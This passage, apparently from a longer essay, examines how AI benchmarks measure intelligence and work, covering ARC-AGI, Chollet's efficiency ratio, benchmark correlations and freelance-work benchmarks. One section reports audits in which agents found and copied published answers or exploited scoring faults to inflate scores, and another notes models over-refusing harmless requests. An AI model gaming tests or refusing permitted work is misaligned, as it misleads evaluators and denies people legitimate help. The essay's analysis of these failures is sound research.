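| Public | Schema harness | Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% |
| Public | OpenAI's two settings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% |
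| Kaggle | One graphics processor, nine hours, no internet | Banwait's agent | 16.53 |
| Kaggle | One graphics processor, nine hours, no internet | Winner of the first milestone prize | 1.21 |

By late July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed three agents that scored 99 per cent or more on the public games. The foundation does not normally verify these scores. Designers can adjust a harness until it works on these particular games, and newer models may have seen the games in training. It is also unclear whether the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. The technical report describes them as easier, but the foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder, with higher scores expected on the semi-private set.

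The Kaggle scores are low partly because competitors are limited to freely available models that fit on one graphics processor and to nine hours for all the games. They can choose the input format, and ARC Prize (2026) reports that all three winners of the first milestone prize, in June, gave their models pictures. The first-place agent could also consult the raw grid or zoom in on part of the board. Its makers, Tufa Labs, attributed their gains to better models and to using images as well as text, and found that hand-made tools made the results worse. Banwait's later score was almost 14 times as high, but Banwait used both a newer model and a different harness, so the improvement cannot be credited to the way the agent presents the board.

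## Can conditions be equal when prior knowledge is not?

Suppose two people get the same riddle, and one of them has heard it before. That person only has to remember the answer, while the other has to work it out. They get the same wording and the same amount of time, but they are doing different tasks, and the tester cannot tell from their scores who did which.

Chen gives conflicting answers to whether a microworld, a simulated test environment, solves the problem of unequal prior knowledge. Chen first writes that people and AI agents in a simulation can "share the same prior knowledge", but later that the tester can control all inputs "beyond the subject's prior knowledge". Only the second can be right, because a tester can teach subjects new things but cannot remove what they already know. In Chen's laundry test, the tester can show a person and a robot the same clouds and explain how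 to read a weather forecast, but the person may already have thirty years' experience of drying laundry outdoors.

### Chollet's ratio

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposes taking prior knowledge into account. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things too. A chess program's skill, however, may come from its programmers or from millions of practice games. Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data, without making it better at anything new.

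Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form,

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. Apart from skill, each quantity is a share of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share that the system has at the start. Experience is the share that it gets from practice, counting only information that is relevant and new to it. Generalization difficulty is the share that is missing from both its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.

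For example, suppose a veteran card player and a novice learn a new card game, and a program that plays it well needs 100 bits of information. For simplicity, assume the three shares do not overlap.

| | Veteran | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | 60 bits | 10 bits |
| Learned from practice | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| Left to work out | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| Test score | 80% | 80% |
| Ratio | 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.2 |

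The novice and the veteran have equal scores, but the novice's ratio is six times as high. The veteran's knowledge lowers the ratio in two ways, because it increases the denominator and leaves less to work out. Someone who knew the whole solution beforehand would get a ratio of zero, however well they played.

Chen objects that this kind of definition assumes unlimited data and a constant speed of learning. Chollet's version assumes neither. It compares how much experience two systems need to reach the same level of skill, and counts the one that needs less as more efficient. But Chen also points out that one student may learn quickly at first and slow down after mastering 90 per cent of a subject, while another starts slowly and is faster at the end. This does apply to Chollet's version, because which student is more efficient can depend on the level the tester picks.

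### No common unit

The main objection to the ratio is that nobody can measure the quantities in it. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on shortest descriptions, and no program can find the shortest description of every object. Even a rough estimate would need a common unit for a baby's inheritance from evolution, an adult's years at school and a model's training.

Two features of Chollet's theory make the objection less severe. Only relevant information counts, so having read every cookbook barely counts against a model in a geometry test. Chollet also thinks that evolution passes on little knowledge, because genes can only record facts that affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time. These points reduce how much prior knowledge a tester has to measure, but they don't provide a way to measure it. For instance, nobody knows how much reading detective novels helps with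 a puzzle about symmetry.

The line between knowledge and intelligence is also unclear. Chollet wants to control for inherited knowledge about the world but not for inherited ways of learning, which he considers part of intelligence. He concedes in a footnote that the brain's navigation system could belong to either category. Training also gives a model both facts and problem-solving methods, and no one can cleanly separate the two.

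Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be "generally impractical" and recommends comparing only systems whose prior knowledge is similar enough. He thus largely abandons the ratio as a measurement and returns to the original problem of making the conditions equal.

The idea behind the ratio can still help when one side clearly knew more. If a model has had far more relevant practice than a person and does worse under otherwise equal conditions, the person has used knowledge more efficiently, however knowledge is measured. If the model does better, the extra practice may be the reason, so the comparison doesn't show which was more efficient.

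### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to put these ideas into practice. As in ConceptARC, the test taker infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, about three per puzzle, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols. They are meant to require only the knowledge that people are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology. This includes knowing that objects hold together and persist, knowing that some things pursue goals, and understanding basic number and geometry. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists are still unsure exactly what people are born knowing.

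The 2019 version had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Each puzzle was solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that require more steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

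The organisers credit much of the earlier progress to better reasoning, but they also suspect that the training data was contaminated. The puzzle files store colours as digits. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they did not tell it the benchmark's name or which digit stood for which colour. The model still correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

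This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material. It does not show that the model had seen any private puzzles, or how much familiarity with the format raised its score. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a person who had studied them might know the code too.

The organisers are more worried about training on the same type of puzzle. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically, and then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, even a private puzzle that the model has never seen may closely resemble those it trained on. The organisers believe something like this has happened, deliberately or not, but the colour code is the only evidence they give.

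Roitblat (2025) had already described a similar shortcut in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. People would label possible grid patterns and the rules behind them, and a model would only report the labels. Roitblat concludes that success on a benchmark cannot show how a system achieved it. That is true of a single score, but testers can rule out some explanations by changing the items, as Lewis and Mitchell tried to do with the letter puzzles.

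A lower score on new items can still have several causes. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Training on grid puzzles could explain this pattern, but so could the greater difficulty of the newer tests. To distinguish between these explanations, testers need to give both the old and the new items to people as well. If people find them equally hard but the model does much worse on the new ones, general difficulty does not explain the model's lower score.

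### Answers found during a test

An AI agent with a web browser or access to files can also find the answers during the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, using a language model to check whether each test allowed a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether the resulting score was misleading.

The audit found misleading shortcuts in 67.0 per cent of the runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and in 66.7 per cent of those on AutoLab, which includes engineering problems. The rate was below 10 per cent in four other sets of runs and zero in five. For the remaining five sets, Shao and colleagues had picked out suspicious runs beforehand, so the rates of 5.7 to 21.7 per cent don't show how common the problem is on those benchmarks, and an overall rate wouldn't be meaningful.

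The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 494 times, and the audit flagged 331 of those passes, or about a third of all attempts. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied the solution.

Shao and colleagues checked the method against 53 Frontier Science runs that they had labelled by hand. It caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer. The true rate of copying may therefore be somewhat higher than the audit suggests. In the other three runs, the model had recalled the answer without using any tools. The audit was not designed to count such cases, so it measures lookup but not contamination.

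Copying was associated with much higher marks. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues attribute the 0.447 difference to access to the answer, based on a comparison with runs on the same tasks that did not use the source. Some of the difference could have other causes, for example if the runs that found the paper were also more thorough.

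In four more comparisons, shortcuts raised the score by 0.621 to 1.00. The largest gain came from a scoring fault that gave full marks to an empty submission, so it did not depend on what the system knew. In another case, the test always listed causes before their effects, which a program that was supposed to work out causes from data could exploit. All five comparisons are individual cases, so they don't show how much shortcuts raise average scores.

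### Practice and coaching in people

People prepare for tests too. Roitblat cites a figure from the College Board, which runs the SAT, that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a student's score on a scale from 400 to 1600. Students who practise for 20 hours are probably keener than most, and they continue to learn at school, so practice may not account for the whole gain. Roitblat points out that language models have had access to far more practice material than anyone could memorise in 20 hours, and considers it absurd to give them aptitude tests. The comparison makes it plausible that models benefit greatly from this material, but does not measure how much.

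Psychologists try to prevent prior knowledge from affecting scores by keeping the test unfamiliar. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, say that ideally a person should not even know what type of question to expect. Otherwise a high score may reflect achievement or expertise, meaning skills learned for tasks of that kind. Repeating a test can raise scores, as coaching can. Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 people nine cognitive tests on 100 occasions over six months, and set aside the general rise in scores expected from repetition before analysing the remaining variation.

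No person could match the amount of practice that the ARC organisers suspect models have had. At 30 seconds each, a million ARC-AGI-1 puzzles would take nearly a year without sleep. Chollet expected that practising on the public puzzles would not improve people's scores, but had not tested this. If he and the organisers are both right, giving people and models the same practice would mainly help the models. Testers could check whether practice helps people by giving practice puzzles to a random half of the human participants and comparing the two halves' scores.

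### Keeping the answers out of reach

Private items prevent developers from training on the exact questions. ARC Prize itself runs entries to its community leaderboard on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But secrecy helps little if the private items closely resemble public ones, and the organisers now think the two sets should be noticeably different in kind. Chollet's ban on harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format does not solve this problem, because a model can learn the format in training, as Gemini 3 did.

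Newly written items protect a test from memorised answers until somebody trains a model on them. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks for language models, regularly replace their tasks for this reason. Each new set needs its own human baseline, because the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. If a new question is drawn from a published paper, a model may already have seen the answer in that paper. Using a program to generate the items would be cheaper, but Chollet warns that developers could work out how the program generates them and build a system that solves them all.

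Invented rules go further because the test taker has to learn something that did not exist before. ARC-AGI-3 used a practical check for whether two games were different enough. They were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. This is a usable version of Chollet's idea of measuring knowledge by program length, but it compares games with each other and cannot show what a particular model has practised.

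GPT-6 Astra's results from ARC Prize showed that the best models can now do well at games with unfamiliar rules. A high score on such games is better evidence of an ability to learn than a high score on a familiar type of puzzle, but it would be weaker evidence if the model's developers had trained it on many similar games.

Chollet also proposed altering tasks that a system already knows. For example, a system trained on the video game Dota 2 could learn a related game that its developers had not seen, and the tester would measure how much play it needed to reach a set standard. Experienced Dota 2 players could take the same test. Both would start with skill at the same game, although they would have acquired it through very different kinds and amounts of practice.

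The simplest way to prevent copying is to limit what the agent can look up. A tester can disconnect the agent from the internet and keep the marking files on a different computer. This does not affect what the model remembers, and it makes the test less like most office jobs, in which people look things up all day. Alternatively, the tester can let both people and agents search, and ask questions whose answers nobody has published.

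### Should knowledge count?

Some researchers would object that these remedies remove part of what a test should measure. Gignac and Szodorai point out that the best-known model of human abilities includes 17 broad abilities, of which four consist of acquired knowledge and only one is the efficiency of learning. They criticise Chollet for putting learning at the core of intelligence. In people, the broad abilities correlate with one another, typically at around 0.60 to 0.65, so those who reason well also tend to know more. Chen's definition also gives knowledge a role, because nobody can accurately predict what will happen in a situation they know nothing about.

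Gignac and Szodorai still insist that the test itself must be new to the person taking it. The two positions are compatible because a vocabulary question can draw on years of reading even if the person never prepared for that question.

Knowledge is a good sign of learning ability only among people who have had similar chances to acquire it. Roitblat cites an old warning from Terman and colleagues that it would be absurd to judge the intelligence of a child from a Spanish-speaking home by an English vocabulary test. The same problem arises with a model, because its developers choose its training data. A large vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the model learns efficiently.

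A test that rewards prior knowledge may still show a good deal about what a model can do. A hospital choosing an AI system to help with diagnosis wants one that knows medicine, and a test that used only invented diseases would leave out much of that knowledge. But someone who claims that the system learns as efficiently as a doctor needs a test on which medical knowledge gives no advantage.

Memorised test answers are harder to defend as knowledge, because they may be useless for any other question. But it is not always clear whether an answer is merely memorised or is useful knowledge. In one AutoLab task, an agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order. It wrote down a published design with 60 comparisons, the fewest possible, and got full marks without any sign of searching for a design itself. Shao and colleagues count the score as misleading.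 Yet an engineer who used the published design at work would have done the job well, and a manager might have objected to spending a week rediscovering it.

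## Do AI systems' scores on one test predict their scores on another?

An IQ test takes an hour or two and leaves out most of what people use their minds for. An employer can still learn something about other abilities from the score, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between such tests. At 0.5, someone one standard deviation above average in vocabulary will typically be about half a standard deviation above average in reasoning.

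Psychologists disagree about why people's scores on different tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes several explanations. A single capacity might affect scores on every test, different tests might draw on many of the same small mental processes, or abilities might help one another to develop. An employer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, as long as the correlations hold among the people who apply.

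A machine that scores well on one test may not score well on others. The Monash program did well on number series and could do almost nothing else. Researchers have therefore treated AI models as test takers and benchmarks as tests, and checked whether scores on different benchmarks correlate.

### The general factor

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations of one another, so they removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The models had scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the average for humans. Two larger samples with more near-duplicates gave very similar results.

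Ilić and Gignac then used factor analysis, a method of finding out how few unseen dimensions could produce a given set of correlations. In the simplest version,

score = loading × general factor + a part specific to the test

with everything in standard deviations. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose algebra has a loading of 0.9 and geometry 0.8. A single factor then implies a correlation of 0.72 between them. If the real correlation is 0.85, the two tests share something that the general factor does not cover, and the researcher can add a second factor for mathematics. Adding factors nearly always improves the fit a little, so researchers also need a rule for when to stop.

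The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. Ilić and Gignac expected four further abilities like those in theories of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

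"General" here means that models' scores on different tests vary together, whether the scores are high or low, so a group of very weak models could have a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement (skills the models acquired in training).

### One dimension or several?

The most detailed recent analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

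Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. One of them, GDPval, measures paid professional work. Zhu tested whether these four measure anything that the other eight don't, and set the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance, which is the variation the benchmarks share. Zhu compared the scores with random data to decide how many factors were real. Each of the 12 benchmarks contributes 1 unit of variance. The largest dimension accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, far more than chance would produce. The second accounted for 0.91, while the second dimension in random data of the same size can reach about 1.57. By this comparison there was only one factor,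 so the economic benchmarks did not have a factor of their own.

The other test was a forecast. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. The gain was small but statistically reliable, and it appeared on three of the four economic benchmarks individually. (It reversed when Zhu used forecasting methods based on decision trees, but those were less accurate overall.)

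The tests give different results because they set different standards for a second dimension. A school can probably predict a pupil's physics mark quite well from the average of their other marks. Knowing that the pupil is a little better at sciences than at languages can improve the prediction slightly, even if that difference is too small to stand out in a table of everyone's marks. Zhu's rule for counting factors was also very demanding with data like these, because the largest dimension left only 2.47 units for the other eleven, and the second would have needed nearly two-thirds of that to pass.

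The forecasts are therefore good evidence that the benchmarks measure more than one thing. They don't suggest that the economic benchmarks are special, because three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than one average did. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, so the result does not show how well academic tests alone would predict economic benchmarks.

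### Newer and larger models

A strong general factor can arise simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose half the models are old and average 30 on both a mathematics test and a history test, while the other half are new and average 70 on both. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and the mathematics and history scores are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the two tests is still 0.8, because the difference between the halves accounts for 400 of the total variance of 500 on each test. But somebody choosing between two new models couldn't use their mathematics scores to predict which is better at history.

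The same thing would happen if a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, since the older ones would do better on nearly every test. Binet avoided this by comparing children of the same age. The correlations between people's test scores that make short tests useful also hold among people of similar age.

In Zhu's data, release date explained about half the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. After the adjustment, one factor still accounted for more than half of the common variance, so models that score higher on one benchmark than their release date would predict tend to do so on others.

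Krakauer dealt with release dates differently, by comparing models from the same period. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, scores on four benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.90. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, the average was 0.43, and the largest dimension accounted for 64 per cent of the variation, down from 92 per cent. Krakauer suggests that models built for step-by-step reasoning had begun to differ from the rest. Four models are far too few to establish this, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant dimension, though it mixes models of different ages.

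Model size is another possible source of the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions, ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it. After Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the average correlation between question groups fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

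Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion produced by size, because it split into two large factors and a smaller one in a model of the data that included the number of parameters. But that model also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the flattening of scores near 0 and 100 per cent. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the split was almost the same (41, 37 and 14 per cent of the common variance, compared with 41, 36 and 14). The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of the rescaling. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters, but it also shows that size is not the whole explanation.

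Even if size explained the entire factor, I doubt "illusion" would be the right word for it. If people with larger brains did better on every mental test, psychologists would say they had found a cause of general ability. The adjustment matters more for practical decisions. Someone comparing a small model with a large one can use the unadjusted correlation, but someone choosing between models of similar size and date should expect a weaker one. Correlations are also weaker when employers choose among very similar applicants.

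The general factor in models also depends on developers' choices. Unlike people, models are designed. Each new model is meant to improve on the last, and companies train on much of the same text and know which benchmarks their customers will look at. As long as developers try to improve everything at once, scores will tend to rise together. But a developer who trains a model for one benchmark can make that model an exception, and the correlation among earlier models would not reveal this.

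### Where the correlations are weak

Even when benchmark scores correlate highly on average, a particular benchmark may not predict a particular skill. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense and eight other tasks that should require it. The tests include judging how an everyday scene is likely to continue, and the other tasks include working out what somebody wrongly believes, recognising sarcasm and following physical changes in a story.

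The commonsense tests predicted performance well on only a few of these tasks. WinoGrande, for example, correlated at 0.88 with the task about false beliefs. But on average, a model's rank changed by six places between a commonsense test and another task. With 23 models, two unrelated rankings would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so six is not much better than chance. Tests of social common sense predicted social tasks better than they predicted other tasks, but no better than the other commonsense tests did.

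Gevers and Daelemans found no statistically significant correlations after controlling for model size, model family and scores on three tests of other abilities. However, with only 23 models and so many controls, the study could have missed even a fairly strong relation. Some of the tasks were also very short. One had only 31 questions, so chance alone could easily change a model's score by nine percentage points, and such noise lowers correlations. Commonsense scores did improve forecasts on the tasks about false beliefs and physical changes for model families not used to fit the forecasts.

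Revising the benchmarks did not make them better predictors of scores on other tests. Gevers and Daelemans also used versions of the four tests with ambiguous questions removed or sentences rephrased. On most of these versions, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the originals. The order changed on the rephrased version of WinoGrande, and scores on that version had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores on the false-belief task.

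*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tests whether benchmarks with the same label correlate more strongly than benchmarks with different labels. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended too much on how answers were formatted. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" correlated with those labelled "knowledge" about as strongly as with each other. This helps anyone who wants to predict one score from another, but it undermines the claim that a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning in particular.

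By contrast, scores on safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often had correlations near or below zero. A good score on one is therefore poor evidence about the others. In one case, a higher score on one benchmark predicted a worse score on another, because models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. These results do not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, since safety may be too varied for a single label.

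The form of a test sometimes affected its results more than its subject did. Scores agreed more closely among benchmarks in which an AI model graded free-form answers than among benchmarks on the same topic. Scores on a bias test called BBQ agreed better with scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score does not distinguish between the two. According to the study, BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

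Tests presented as measures of intelligence have the same problem. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their positions on LMArena, a ranking based on human preferences. Models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily rank higher, and ARC scores were also an unreliable guide to performance on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. They propose measuring generality instead, defined as average performance over a wide range of tasks. Zhu's results give this some support, since the average of eleven benchmarks predicted scores on the twelfth well. However, an average over poorly chosen tasks would be no better than a single bad test.

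### Agents on unseen tasks

Rankings can also change when the tasks are new but the subject and format stay the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 149 teams built AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard, and the organisers later tested agents on hidden tasks.

In the contest's planning section, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams correlated at 0.69. In the section on carrying out tasks, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13. With so few teams, the second figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45, so it doesn't show that the public ranking was useless. The planning result is more informative, and there the public ranking was a fair guide to the hidden one, although scores fell by 11.3 points on average and many teams were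 tied, with only eight different public scores among the 20. If the teams in the hidden test were mainly the stronger ones, range restriction would also have lowered both correlations. Patel and colleagues cite a separate analysis of six agent benchmarks, whose rankings correlated at between 0.32 and 0.85.

They propose to rank agents by what they call predictive validity, using a score of the form

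average score − β × instability of rank − γ × unevenness of scores

The average also has a weight. Instability is how much an agent's rank changes across new sets of tasks, and unevenness is how much its score varies from task to task. An agent that came first on the original tasks but ninth and fourteenth on new ones could rank below one that came third or fourth every time.

The new tasks would be of three kinds. Some would be a random sample held back from the original benchmark. Others would involve different equipment, such as hydraulic pumps for agents previously ranked on chillers. The rest would be old tasks reworded, for instance with "Chiller 6" renamed "Unit-CHX-06". Patel and colleagues have not yet chosen the weights or tested the formula. They promise to publish their position as refuted if a controlled study fails to meet their conditions. One condition is that rankings on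 old and new tasks correlate below 0.85 in at least two of the three comparisons.

The name is slightly misleading, because predictive validity is a property of a test, not of a single agent. The formula rewards consistent performance, which is useful because a buyer's tasks will differ from the benchmark's. But it still predicts performance on test tasks, and qualities that no test measures would not affect the ranking. Patel and colleagues describe a comparison in which two types of agent had similar scores on single requests, but one took 4.2 times as long to respond to follow-up requests.

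### How often benchmark makers check

Scores on different benchmarks could agree because of a skill that helps with tests and little else, such as following instructions about the format of an answer. Zhu acknowledges that both tests in that study are confined to one leaderboard and do not show whether scores predict performance in professional work.

Benchmark makers seldom provide the missing evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned earlier, found evidence of construct validity for only 53.4 per cent of them. The 29 expert reviewers set a low bar, counting, for example, an argument that the design captured what users want. Of the benchmarks, 35.2 per cent included a comparison with others for similar abilities. Only 16.0 per cent used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the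 rest cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

Bean and colleagues also found that only 31.2 per cent of the benchmarks came with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in ordinary language.

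## Do AI benchmark scores predict performance in real work?

An employer can check a hiring test by recording applicants' scores, hiring some of them and comparing the scores with their work a year later. A proper check of an AI benchmark would follow the same plan. Researchers would test many systems, including weak ones, because a narrow range of ability lowers the correlation between scores and job performance. They would publish the scores before the work began, so that nobody could choose the best-fitting benchmark afterwards. They would then give every system the same real jobs and measure the results with something other than a benchmark, such as the number of invoices an accountant had to correct. They would also have people take the test and do the jobs, to find out whether a score means the same for a person as for a machine.

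Measuring how well benchmark scores predict performance at work requires many systems. If ten systems show a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.86. With forty systems, it narrows to between 0.22 and 0.70, provided they are not variants of the same few models.

Existing studies meet parts of this standard. Some measure real work but cover few systems, while others cover many systems but compare benchmark scores with a second benchmark instead of real work. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 papers in which 83 per cent measured technical performance and 30 per cent included an evaluation centred on people, but only 15 per cent did both.

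### Benchmarks built from paid work

When researchers can't observe AI systems in the workplace, they can test them on tasks taken from real jobs instead. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *GDPval*, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a finished product such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's product with the human one without knowing which was which.

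GDPval's main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie at least half the time, so anything well above 50 per cent means that graders usually find the AI's work at least as good. The best model in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48 per cent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. (The GDPval figures that Zhu analysed are of another kind. They are ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and rank models against one another.)

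*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 whole freelance projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include designing a ring, drawing a floor plan with pictures of a new bathroom, and animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. The professionals who did the work supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished product. Half the projects took them more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

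According to Scale Labs, which runs the grading, three evaluators judge each piece of AI work by majority vote. They ask whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's version does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the project counts are calculated from its percentages.

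| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. That figure covered only the 218 projects that the evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model.

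The rise is only partly due to better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models a stronger harness, in which one agent revises its work after a second agent criticises it. Each model also had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

The automation rate also counts every project equally, although prices vary widely. Half the projects cost $200 or less, while the whole set is worth about $144,000. A system that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50 per cent but would do at most 17 per cent of the work by value.

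### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71 per cent of comparisons on GDPval but completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The length of the projects might explain the gap. If a project consisted of ten tasks like those in GDPval, all ten had to succeed and the results were independent, a system that succeeds at 71 per cent of tasks would complete about 3 per cent of projects (0.71¹⁰).

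The match is probably a coincidence. If length were the main obstacle, systems should do worse on the projects that took people longest, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Current models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. The pattern is uncertain because the newest models completed so few projects, but it doesn't support length as the explanation.

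The difference in the kind of work is a better explanation. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Many projects in their own benchmark involve three-dimensional models, video or sound. For these, a system has to operate specialist software and check the result closely, and current agents are worse at this than at writing. The benchmarks also set different standards. A slightly clumsy report can still be better than a colleague's, but a client will reject a video in which the voice and the pictures don't match.

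These differences can change the systems' ranking as well as their scores, since a company may have trained its model mainly on documents and spreadsheets. Chance can also change the ranking. The five lowest systems in the table completed between three and ten projects each, so a few borderline decisions could reorder them. Even the difference between GPT-5.5, which completed 15 projects, and Opus 4.8, which completed 20, is too small to be statistically significant.

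Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are clearly defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The selection of projects supports this point, since Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required dealing with other people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

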